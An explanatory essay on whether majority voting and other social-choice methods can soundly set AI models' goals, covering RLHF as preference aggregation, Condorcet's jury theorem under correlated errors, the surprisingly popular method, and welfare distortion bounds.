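# Can a majority vote be trusted to set an AI's goals? The limits of social choice for AI alignment

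## What does it mean to take an AI's goals from a vote, and in what sense can a majority be wrong?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as they should. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides it into two parts. The technical part is how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to build in. An answer to the normative part gives a system its normative target, the standard of good behaviour that developers train or build it to meet.

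One proposal is for a developer to collect many people's preferences about an AI's goals and combine them with an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns individual preferences into one collective choice, ranking or score. Voting rules are the most familiar example. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation rules, goes back to the 18th-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. It took its modern form in the 1950s with the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

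People disagree about values, and it is hard to see what would entitle one company or school of philosophy to settle the matter for everyone else. Taking an AI's goals from a vote is attractive because it at least gives each person the same say. But a majority can choose bad goals, and an AI that meets them will behave badly.

### How people's judgments reach a model

A language model trained only to predict internet text may produce repetitive or harmful output, so developers train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps.

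It starts with comparisons. An annotator, a person whose judgments of AI responses go into training, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives any response a score, including responses that no annotator ever saw. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

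probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

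That last step can magnify a disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the original model gave the two responses equally often. The fitted gap in scores is then about 0.41. Under Halpern and colleagues' formula for the result of training, a light push towards high scores makes the model give A 60% of the time, matching the annotators. A push ten times as strong makes it give A about 98% of the time, so the response that the other 40% prefer almost disappears from the model's output.

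Developers typically treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This is reasonable when a question has an agreed answer. But Halpern and colleagues argue that when people want different things, fitting one score to all of them is preference aggregation as well as statistics, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the score. Others fit the raw choices, which under ideal conditions ranks responses by how often people prefer each one to the alternatives, as a Borda count would.

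The other way to set a target is to write down principles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the best-known form of this approach, constitutional AI. People write a list of principles. A language model revises its own drafts to fit them, one principle at a time, and the revised drafts become training examples. A model also compares pairs of responses using the principles, and the developer fits the reward model to these comparisons instead of human annotators' comparisons. Human judgment enters mainly through the list. People can still disagree about what belongs on it, so somebody has to decide who contributes and how to reconcile what they want.

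Leading laboratories now combine the two routes. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it treats as the "final authority" on how they should behave. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the later stages of training aim to align the models with the values in the constitution, and that crowd workers also help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

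OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets out principles that the company trains its models to follow, though OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the models follow these principles. In March 2026 OpenAI described the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and said it was investing in ways to gather public feedback on it.

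Companies write these texts and outsiders comment on them, but no electorate makes the final decision. Anthropic, for example, consulted various experts and earlier Claude models about its constitution. Something closer to voting happens in the comparisons, where the voters are the people data platforms recruit. Taking an AI's goals from a vote in the full sense would mean giving a much wider public a binding say over either the principles or the behaviour itself.

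### What it takes to win a vote

Suppose three people must decide how an AI model should respond when a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. It could answer in full, answer with a warning, or refuse. A list of every person's ranking of the options is a preference profile, and theirs looks like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
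| Omar | Warning | Refusal | Full answer |
| Inge | Refusal | Warning | Full answer |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first choices wins. Here each option has one, so there is a three-way tie, and no option has a majority, which would take the first choices of more than half the voters. But the warning wins if we compare the options two at a time. Omar and Inge prefer it to the full answer, and Ruth and Omar prefer it to refusal. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is called the Condorcet winner.

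Suppose Inge now decides that a warning makes the answer look officially approved, and moves the warning from second place to last. Ruth and Inge now prefer the full answer to the warning, Ruth and Omar prefer the warning to refusal, and Omar and Inge prefer refusal to the full answer. This is a majority cycle, in which each voter's ranking is consistent but the group's is not. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem is general. With three or more options, any rule for combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator.

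In larger groups these ideas can give very different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which the plurality winner is the first choice of eight voters and the last choice of the other 13.

A vote can also produce a bad result without a cycle or a poor choice of rule. Suppose more than half of the voters, a solid majority, agree with one another about everything being decided. Their favourite option has more than half of the first choices and wins every head-to-head contest, so there is no cycle. If that option is bad, switching between plurality and head-to-head voting will not help, because both rules choose it.

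The best-known formal case for majority rule concerns the simplest situation, a choice between two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states as follows, in substance:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
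- Anonymity: if voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody else changes, the result does not move away from it, and a tie breaks in its favour.

If six voters split three to three and all of them switch sides, the split is still three to three. Under anonymity the result must stay the same, and under neutrality it must reverse, so it can only be a tie. If one voter then changes sides from this tie, positive responsiveness means that voter's new side wins, and further changes in the same direction cannot undo the win. The side with more votes therefore always wins. An odd number of voters needs only a small variation on this argument.

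These conditions concern how the result depends on the ballots, not whether the outcome is good, and the ballots record only which side each person took. Neutrality even prevents a rule from treating an option differently because of what it is. Suppose a developer wanted to require a two-thirds vote before a model could give out dangerous information, with refusal as the default. That rule would violate neutrality, as does a jury system that presumes innocence and requires a large majority to convict. The encyclopedia allows that such a departure may sometimes be justifiable, but the justification would have to come from a view about the options, which May's conditions don't provide.

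### Four ways a majority can be wrong

The word "wrong" covers several different things here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A majority can be mistaken about facts. Much of what annotators express is belief about which response is accurate, rather than taste. If most of them believe that antibiotics cure colds, they will favour the response that recommends antibiotics, and the reward model will score such advice highly for every user. Recruiting more annotators who share the belief does not help, but giving annotators better information might.

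When some voters have more at stake than others, a vote can go wrong even if nobody is mistaken. Imagine that 90 users slightly prefer an assistant that leaves out descriptions of images, because its replies are shorter, but ten blind users can hardly use the assistant without those descriptions. Suppose we measure how good an option is for each person in units of utility. If leaving out the descriptions gives each of the 90 users one unit and takes 20 units from each of the ten, the majority wins 90 to 10, but the group loses 200 units to gain 90. The ballots don't reveal this problem because they record only which option each person prefers (ordinal information). Detecting it requires also knowing how much each person prefers that option (cardinal information).

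The case of a majority that wants what is bad for it is harder to pin down. Gabriel asks whether an AI agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person, and the same question arises for a whole population. Most users of a companion chatbot might choose, in comparison after comparison, the response that flatters them and keeps them talking, and be lonelier after a year. If they would choose differently once they knew this, their error is factual. The distinctive case is a majority that would still choose the flattery, like a smoker who knows the risks and goes on smoking. Some philosophers would deny that this is an error, because they hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Anyone who thinks the vote has failed here needs another account of what is good for people.

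Finally, a majority may be willing to harm others, or may ignore those who have no vote. A public that sets the goals of an AI system for managing livestock farms might ask for the cheapest possible meat, whatever this does to the animals. The animals lack standing, meaning that their preferences and interests are not included in the aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that small children and non-human animals might need others to represent them. A more detailed ballot would have revealed the need of the blind users, who did vote, but no improvement to the ballot will reveal the interests of those who never receive one. Even where the victims do have votes, a majority may know that it is harming them and not mind.

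### Wrong by what standard?

Calling any of these results wrong means measuring it against something other than the vote. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this "an independent standard of correct decisions". The standard for the antibiotics is medical fact, and few people will dispute that it exists. The standard for the image descriptions is total welfare, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. The standard for the chatbot is an account of a good life, and for the livestock it is a view about what people owe to animals. Voters disagree more about the standard itself with each step down this list.

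Proceduralists base their reply on that disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes pure proceduralism as the view that a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from a fair process, whatever the decision is. Its defenders argue that people share no standard for judging outcomes and will go on disagreeing about reasons, so only a fair way of resolving the disagreement can make a result legitimate. May's defence of majority rule relies on a view of this kind. In the case of AI, proceduralists would reply that overruling a fair vote because the majority "got it wrong" merely gives one party to the dispute more power than the rest.

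The philosopher David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair, so if fairness were all that mattered, there would be no reason to prefer a vote. Proceduralists answer that voting is fair in a special way, because it publicly treats people as equals or keeps some from being subordinate to the decisions of others. Estlund himself holds that a legitimate procedure must be fair and must also, in terms that all reasonable points of view can accept, do better than chance at reaching good decisions. In a 2023 book, Fabienne Peter likewise denies that legitimacy depends only on respect for the will of the citizens, and asks what follows when democratic decisions fail to track what there is most reason to do.

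Gabriel holds that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people "could be mistaken". He also thinks that the central task is to find fair principles for alignment, rather than to identify the true moral theory and encode it in machines. These positions are compatible because legitimacy and correctness are different properties. A fair vote may give a developer the right to train a model on the result, even if the result is bad medical advice. Proceduralism is therefore a serious answer to who may decide, but it does not show that a majority cannot err.

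The argument from equality also justifies less than it may seem to, because it applies to votes in which the people affected take part as equals. The workers who compare responses for an AI company are not an electorate of that kind, and the animals on the farm took no part in any procedure.

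## When does a majority find the right answer, and when does voting make an error worse?

Some questions, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, have a correct answer that does not depend on how anyone votes. In 1785 Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to find such an answer. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, is the main mathematical support for epistemic democracy, the view that voting is valuable because it tends to find correct answers. Conitzer and colleagues appeal to that view in arguing that social choice should guide AI alignment.

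In Condorcet's jury theorem, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, and it is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

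### How size magnifies a tendency

For n voters, the formula adds up the chances of every count that gives the correct side a majority:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters they are. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups need only a very slight individual advantage:

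| Voters | Correct majority if p = 0.51 | Correct majority if p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

On average, 51% of the voters in the middle column are right. With 101 voters, chance typically moves that share by about five percentage points in either direction, so the majority is often wrong. With 10,001 voters, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the majority is nearly always right. By the same arithmetic, if voters are slightly more often wrong than right, a large vote is almost certain to give the wrong answer.

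If each of 100,000 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about one chance in eight billion of being wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat this result as a warning in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012). Real electorates are not infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact, so at least one premise of the calculation must be false.

Voting can find the right answer even when there are more than two options. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that each voter only has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, if each voter has a 40% chance of picking the right answer out of three, and 35% and 25% chances of picking the wrong ones, a very large group will find the right answer.

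### When voters share a mistake

Independence is much harder to defend. Voters who cast secret ballots can't copy one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks many economists, who never communicate, whether a recession is coming. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same wrong prediction. A shared theory can have the same effect, and so can weather that gives everyone a headache.

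Suppose that annotators check medical claims against the same popular website. The site is reliable on four questions in five, and on those each annotator is right 70% of the time. On the rest it misleads them, and each is right only 30% of the time. Their average competence is 62%, and a majority of 10,001 independent voters with that competence would practically never be wrong. But a majority of 11 of these annotators is wrong on about 25% of questions, a majority of 101 is wrong on about 20%, and adding more annotators never brings the error rate below 20%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, in the limit, the majority is wrong exactly as often as the voters' shared situation pushes their competence below one half. It also shows that if γ is the correlation between any two voters' correctness, the vote share of a group of any size varies at least as much as that of 1/γ independent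 voters. In the website example γ is about 0.11, so 1/γ is about nine voters.

Across all questions, the large group is still right more often than one annotator, 80% of the time against 62%. But on the questions where the site misleads, a single annotator has a 30% chance of being right, a majority vote of 11 has an 8% chance, and a majority vote of 10,001 has almost none. The developer sees a split of about 70 to 30 whether or not the site misleads.

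Copying does similar damage. If each voter would be right 60% of the time alone but has a 20% chance of repeating an opinion leader's view, then only 48% of the others vote correctly when the leader is wrong. The majority in a huge electorate is then right only as often as the leader.

One way to rescue the theorem is to hold the shared influences fixed. Given what the banks' figures appeared to show, the economists' remaining errors may well be independent. If each voter is also more likely than not to be right under every possible set of shared influences, the majority again approaches certainty. But this second condition is rarely plausible. *Jury Theorems*, a later handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on CCTV. Jurors who judge most trials well will get nearly all such trials wrong. If we describe the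 jury's task loosely, as judging criminal trials, its members are competent but not independent. Adding the CCTV footage and the other details to the description makes them independent, but then they are no longer competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that neither description justifies both premises.

Their own theorem also assumes that voters are independent given the shared influences, but it makes a weaker assumption about competence. Competence may fall below one half on some questions, provided that it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable across questions, but they do not approach certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the limit as the probability that the shared influences favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side, which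 is 80% for the annotators and their website.

Developers who use AI models as judges face the same problem, often in a worse form. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 reasoning questions, where the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. On one of the sets, they were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had been independent. The best single model matched or beat the panel every time, ignoring differences that could be due to chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

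Using more capable models may not make a majority vote more reliable, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors. Voting can still help when errors only partly overlap. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three different ways to classify speakers at council meetings, and about a quarter of each method's errors were unique to it. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three methods alone.

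### Can the votes show that the majority is wrong?

A vote count alone cannot show which option is correct. If 60% of voters choose A over B, A may be correct and each voter right 60% of the time, or B may be correct and each voter right only 40% of the time. The expected vote split is the same in both cases.

We can't judge whether a majority is right from the size of its lead either, unless we already know p, each voter's probability of being right. If voters are independent and equally competent, and the two options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a majority with a lead of d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this formula to 14 advisers who split 8 to 6. With p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.845. With p = 0.3, the same formula gives 0.155, and a bigger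 lead would make the probability even smaller.

When we know how competent each voter is, majority rule may not be the best rule. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and says A, while five voters who are each right 60% of the time say B. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0092. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.0078. So A is more likely to be correct, even though it lost five to one.

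Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right, and chooses the side with the greater total. Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) that this holds when voters are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Using natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five 60% voters total 2.03, so it takes six of them to outvote the 90% voter. When everyone is equally competent, the rule reduces to an ordinary majority vote.

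Ignoring differences in competence can make a group's decisions less accurate. If two of the 60% voters join the 90% voter on equal terms, the majority is right only 79% of the time, down from 90% when the 90% voter decided alone.

A voter who is right exactly half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that a negative weight reverses that person's vote. This makes sense for a faulty instrument, but it would be hard to tell citizens that their ballots will count for the side they opposed. Even positive weights move some way towards rule by experts.

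In practice, p is hard to find. It depends on the kind of question, since someone who reads X-rays well may know nothing about tax. The usual method is to test people on past questions with known answers, but short tests mislead. Someone who gets three out of three right has an estimated competence of 100%, and the formula gives that person infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that once competence has to be estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of voters. A more cautious weight, the estimated competence minus one half, is never infinite, but it wastes much of what a single outstanding expert could contribute.

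In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimate the accuracy of AI models without an answer key, using how the models' answers vary together. But they assume that every model does at least as well as random guessing, which rules out a crowd that is mostly wrong. Weighting the models' votes also doesn't make their errors independent. Established methods of this type that Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

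### The surprisingly popular answer

A different approach is to ask voters to predict how others will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what percentage of the others would say yes. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers then chose what they call the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that received a larger share of the vote than people had predicted on average. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no mostly knew that they were in a minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual vote, so the method chose no.

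To see why this should work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but don't know which situation they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote lie between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60% if the true answer is no, which is below the average prediction, and 90% if the true answer is yes, which is above it. The majority says yes in both cases, but comparing the vote with the average prediction shows which answer is correct.

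Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with idealised versions of two questions, the second being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
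| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

If two questions draw the same votes and the same confidence levels but have different correct answers, no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

The experiments covered 490 items. Students and other members of two universities judged state capitals, online workers answered general knowledge questions, dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for the capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted near-even splits, so the answer that was more popular than predicted was usually the majority answer.

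These figures do not show how much the method would help on ordinary questions. The researchers always asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital, which makes the Philadelphia mistake more likely, and they picked the general knowledge items so that the majority would be wrong on about half. In the art study, the majority did worse than its average member, as the jury theorem predicts when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. Each professional reasoned that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared reason once per person. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

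Later researchers extended the method to rankings. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the extended method beat conventional voting rules even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reports good results when each person ranks only a few of the options.

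The surprisingly popular method has done less well at forecasting, where its gains over a majority vote were small and depended on respondents who actually knew more about the subject. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) had psychology students predict 216 American football games. The majority was right about 53.9% of them and the surprisingly popular answer about 51.4%. Among the students who scored best on a football quiz, the surprisingly popular answer was slightly ahead, at 60.2% to 59.0%. It also had a small lead among well-informed respondents on the 2018 US elections (82.7% to 79.6%) and among basketball enthusiasts (67.3% to 65.9%). Among respondents who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it did worse than a majority vote, at 71.8% to 77.3%.

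The method can only use knowledge that somebody in the group has. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. If every annotator has read the same misleading website and none has better information, there is no informed minority for the method to identify.

The method can also endorse a minority view just because more people hold it than respondents expect. If 20% of respondents believe a vaccine contains microchips, and the average prediction is 10%, the method would endorse that belief. The guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that people know how the vote would go if each answer were true. Respondents may also cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward accurate predictions and honest answers.

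Ai and colleagues studied voting among AI models of unequal ability, with predictions computed from the models' past answers. They found that in this setting an ordinary majority favours the correct answer, on average, by at least as much as the method does. They think models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in human crowds.

### Questions with no answer key

All of these results assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorems do not require moral facts to be independent of human beings, and that a standard a society constructed before the vote would suffice. The wording of the ballot also matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether they preferred to remain in the European Union would have elicited a preference,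 whereas asking whether membership was better for the country calls for a judgment that could be mistaken. An annotator who says which response they prefer may not be making a claim that the theorems cover.

Even if moral questions have correct answers, we have no reason to put p, the probability that a voter is right, above one half for any particular question. A developer can test annotators' medical knowledge against established medicine, but marking a test of moral competence requires answers to the questions that the vote was supposed to decide. The developer therefore can't weight votes by competence without privileging some people's moral judgment from the start. Independence is also doubtful, since people in one society learn their moral ideas from the same language, laws and schools. If those sources are wrong about something, adding more voters from that society will make the majority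 more likely to endorse the mistake.

The surprisingly popular method looks more promising because it needs no answer key, and Prelec and colleagues recommend it for questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different public policy. Suppose that 40% of respondents say it is wrong to keep hens in cages, but respondents predicted, on average, that only 25% would say so. The method would select "wrong" as the answer. The minority may have noticed something others missed, or people who object to cages may just tend to keep quiet about it. To rule out the second explanation, respondents would have to know how many people would object if cages were wrong and how many would object if they were not, and nobody has observed both. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on capitals, lesions and prices, where they could look up the answer, so its success there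 is little evidence that it works for moral questions.

The methods are more useful for the factual beliefs on which moral judgments often rest. Researchers can investigate whether caged hens show signs of chronic stress, and a developer could test what voters know about it. A ballot that asks only whether cages are wrong doesn't record whether a voter who approves of them is mistaken about the hens' stress or doesn't mind it.

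## How much welfare can a majority vote lose when everyone knows their own interests?

Suppose 100 people vote between two settings for an AI assistant, and each knows exactly how good each setting would be for them. Setting A is better for 51 people, by 0.01 units of utility each. Setting B is better for the other 49, by one unit each. A wins by 51 votes to 49. The majority gains 0.51 units in total and the minority gives up 49, about 96 times as much.

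The jury theorem doesn't help here, since every voter is already right about their own interests. A different aggregation rule doesn't help either, because the ballots would be the same if the 51 cared intensely and the 49 hardly at all, and A would then be the better choice.

### Measuring the loss

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this problem in 2006, called distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, define it as the largest possible value of

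total utility of the best option / total utility of the option the rule picks,

taken over every preference profile and every set of utilities that fits the profile. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. A distortion of 3 means that the best option can be up to three times as good as the winner.

Without further assumptions, majority rule has unlimited distortion. If we count each person's utility from their less preferred setting as zero, the ratio in the example is 96. Cutting the majority's gain from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ratio to 961.

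Researchers therefore often assume that each person's utilities are never negative and sum to 1. With two options, someone who is nearly indifferent gets about ½ from each, and someone who cares only about B gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Suppose half of n voters are nearly indifferent but lean towards A, and the other half care only about B. A's total is then about n/4 and B's is about 3n/4, a ratio of 3. A needs slightly more than half the votes to win outright, so the ratio approaches 3 without reaching it.

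The bound is tighter for larger majorities. If a share s of the voters choose A, each of them gets at least ½ from it, so A's total is at least sn/2. The two totals sum to n, so the ratio of B's total to A's is at most 2/s − 1.

| Share voting for the winner | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.92 |
| 60% | 2.33 |
| 75% | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.22 |

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the assumption can lower the ratio without reducing the loss. The opening example fits the assumption if the 51 get 0.505 from A and 0.495 from B, while the 49 get 0 from A and 1 from B. The ratio falls from 96 to 2.9, but choosing A still loses 48.49 units on balance, because the only change is added utility that people receive whichever setting wins. In the earlier image-description case, where 90 users outvoted ten blind users, the same rescaling gives a ratio of just 1.12, although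 the ten can still hardly use the assistant.

Another common assumption is that voters and options have positions in a space of opinions, and that the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad the option is for that voter. The aim is then to minimise total distance. Suppose A and B are one unit apart, half the voters are midway between them and lean towards A, and the other half are at B. The total distance is 3n/4 for A and n/4 for B, so the ratio is again 3.

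Majority rule can't do worse than this with two options. If A and B are one unit apart, everyone who prefers A is at least half a unit from B. So if A wins among n voters, their total distance from B is at least n/4. At most half the voters prefer B, and each of them is at most one unit farther from A than from B, so the total distance from A exceeds the total from B by at most n/2. Since n/2 is at most twice B's total, A's total is at most three times B's.

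This model suits political opinions better than it suits the image descriptions. A blind user and a sighted user may hold the same opinions about how an assistant should behave and still have very different amounts to lose.

### What happens with more options

When each voter's utilities sum to 1, the possible loss grows quickly with the number of options, m. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first choices, and each of those voters gets at least 1/m from it, so its total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that picks a single winner from rankings has a distortion that grows more slowly than this.

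A Borda count can do much worse. Suppose three voters have different first choices, A, C and D, and all of them rank B second. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, B wins with six points, since no other option can score more than five. But if each voter cares only about their first choice, B is worth nothing to anyone. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that the Borda count's distortion is unlimited even when each voter's utilities sum to 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out the corresponding losses for RLHF.

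Choosing by lottery limits the welfare loss. In the tied example with two options, a coin toss gives an expected total of n/2, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) proved that with m options, no lottery based on rankings can guarantee a distortion that grows more slowly than √m. They also found a lottery that comes very close to that limit, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) found one that reaches it in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Ignoring constant factors, the distortion with 100 options is 10 with this lottery, compared with 10,000 without one.

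Ebadian and colleagues did this with methods for electing representative committees, in which as many voters as possible have an option they rank highly. If a rule is unlikely to choose a large group's favourites, it risks a large welfare loss whenever that group cares strongly and everyone else is indifferent.

If a voter's loss from an option is their distance from it, the bound does not grow with the number of options. A Condorcet winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times the best option's, because the winner beats that option head to head and the two-option argument applies. Majority cycles can leave no Condorcet winner, but in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that guarantees a factor of at most three in every case.

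Lotteries again do better, and researchers have nearly settled how much better. In August 2026, *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered the best known guarantee from about 2.75 to 2.5. In September, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248. No lottery can have a guarantee below 2.1126.

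### When does the majority maximise total utility?

Distortion describes the worst case, which may be rare. If everyone has the same amount at stake in a choice between two options, the majority always picks the one with more total utility. If stakes are unequal, the majority still picks the better option unless the minority's average stake is large enough to make up for its smaller numbers. The minority's average stake must be more than 1.5 times the majority's to outweigh a 60% majority, and more than nine times to outweigh a 90% majority. It needs to be only just over 4% larger to outweigh a 51% majority.

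Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, states the condition using how much each voter gains from A over B, with losses counted as negative. A wins the vote if the median gain is positive, and it has the higher total utility if the mean gain is positive. In the opening example the median is 0.01 and the mean is −0.48, so A wins even though B has the higher total utility.

Pivato proves that if voters' utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve), a large electorate will almost certainly have a Condorcet winner that also maximises total utility. For example, with seven options and 10,000 voters, the probability is at least 97.5%. Pivato extends the result to any distribution in which the mean and median gains have the same sign. This condition excludes cases where a small group has so much more at stake than other voters that the mean and median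 gains have opposite signs.

Boutilier and colleagues also found that voting rules lose much less welfare on average than in the worst case. If each voter's utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution, the Borda count gives the highest expected total utility of any rule, even though its worst-case distortion is unlimited.

Some evidence from real political questions supports this. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) asked 647 Californians about four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, on subjects such as bilingual education and teachers' tenure. Respondents said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. The researchers split the respondents into two samples, giving eight majority decisions. In seven, the side with more votes also had more points. The exception was an immigration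 proposition that lost by 129 votes to 125 in one sample.

But everyone had the same 100 points, so the survey could not detect whether some people had more at stake overall. It supports majority voting on broad political questions more than on features that a few people depend on. People's stakes are probably similar enough for a majority vote on how long an AI system's typical reply should be, but they are much less likely to be similar on whether it should support a minority language or a screen reader.

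Voluntary voting can also make the result depend on how strongly people prefer each option. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) models elections in which voting takes effort and people may stay at home. A person votes if their stake, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result, outweighs the effort, so people with more at stake turn out more often. If 90% of people prefer A and the other 10% prefer B more than nine times as strongly, B wins a large election because its supporters turn out at more than nine times the rate of A's supporters.

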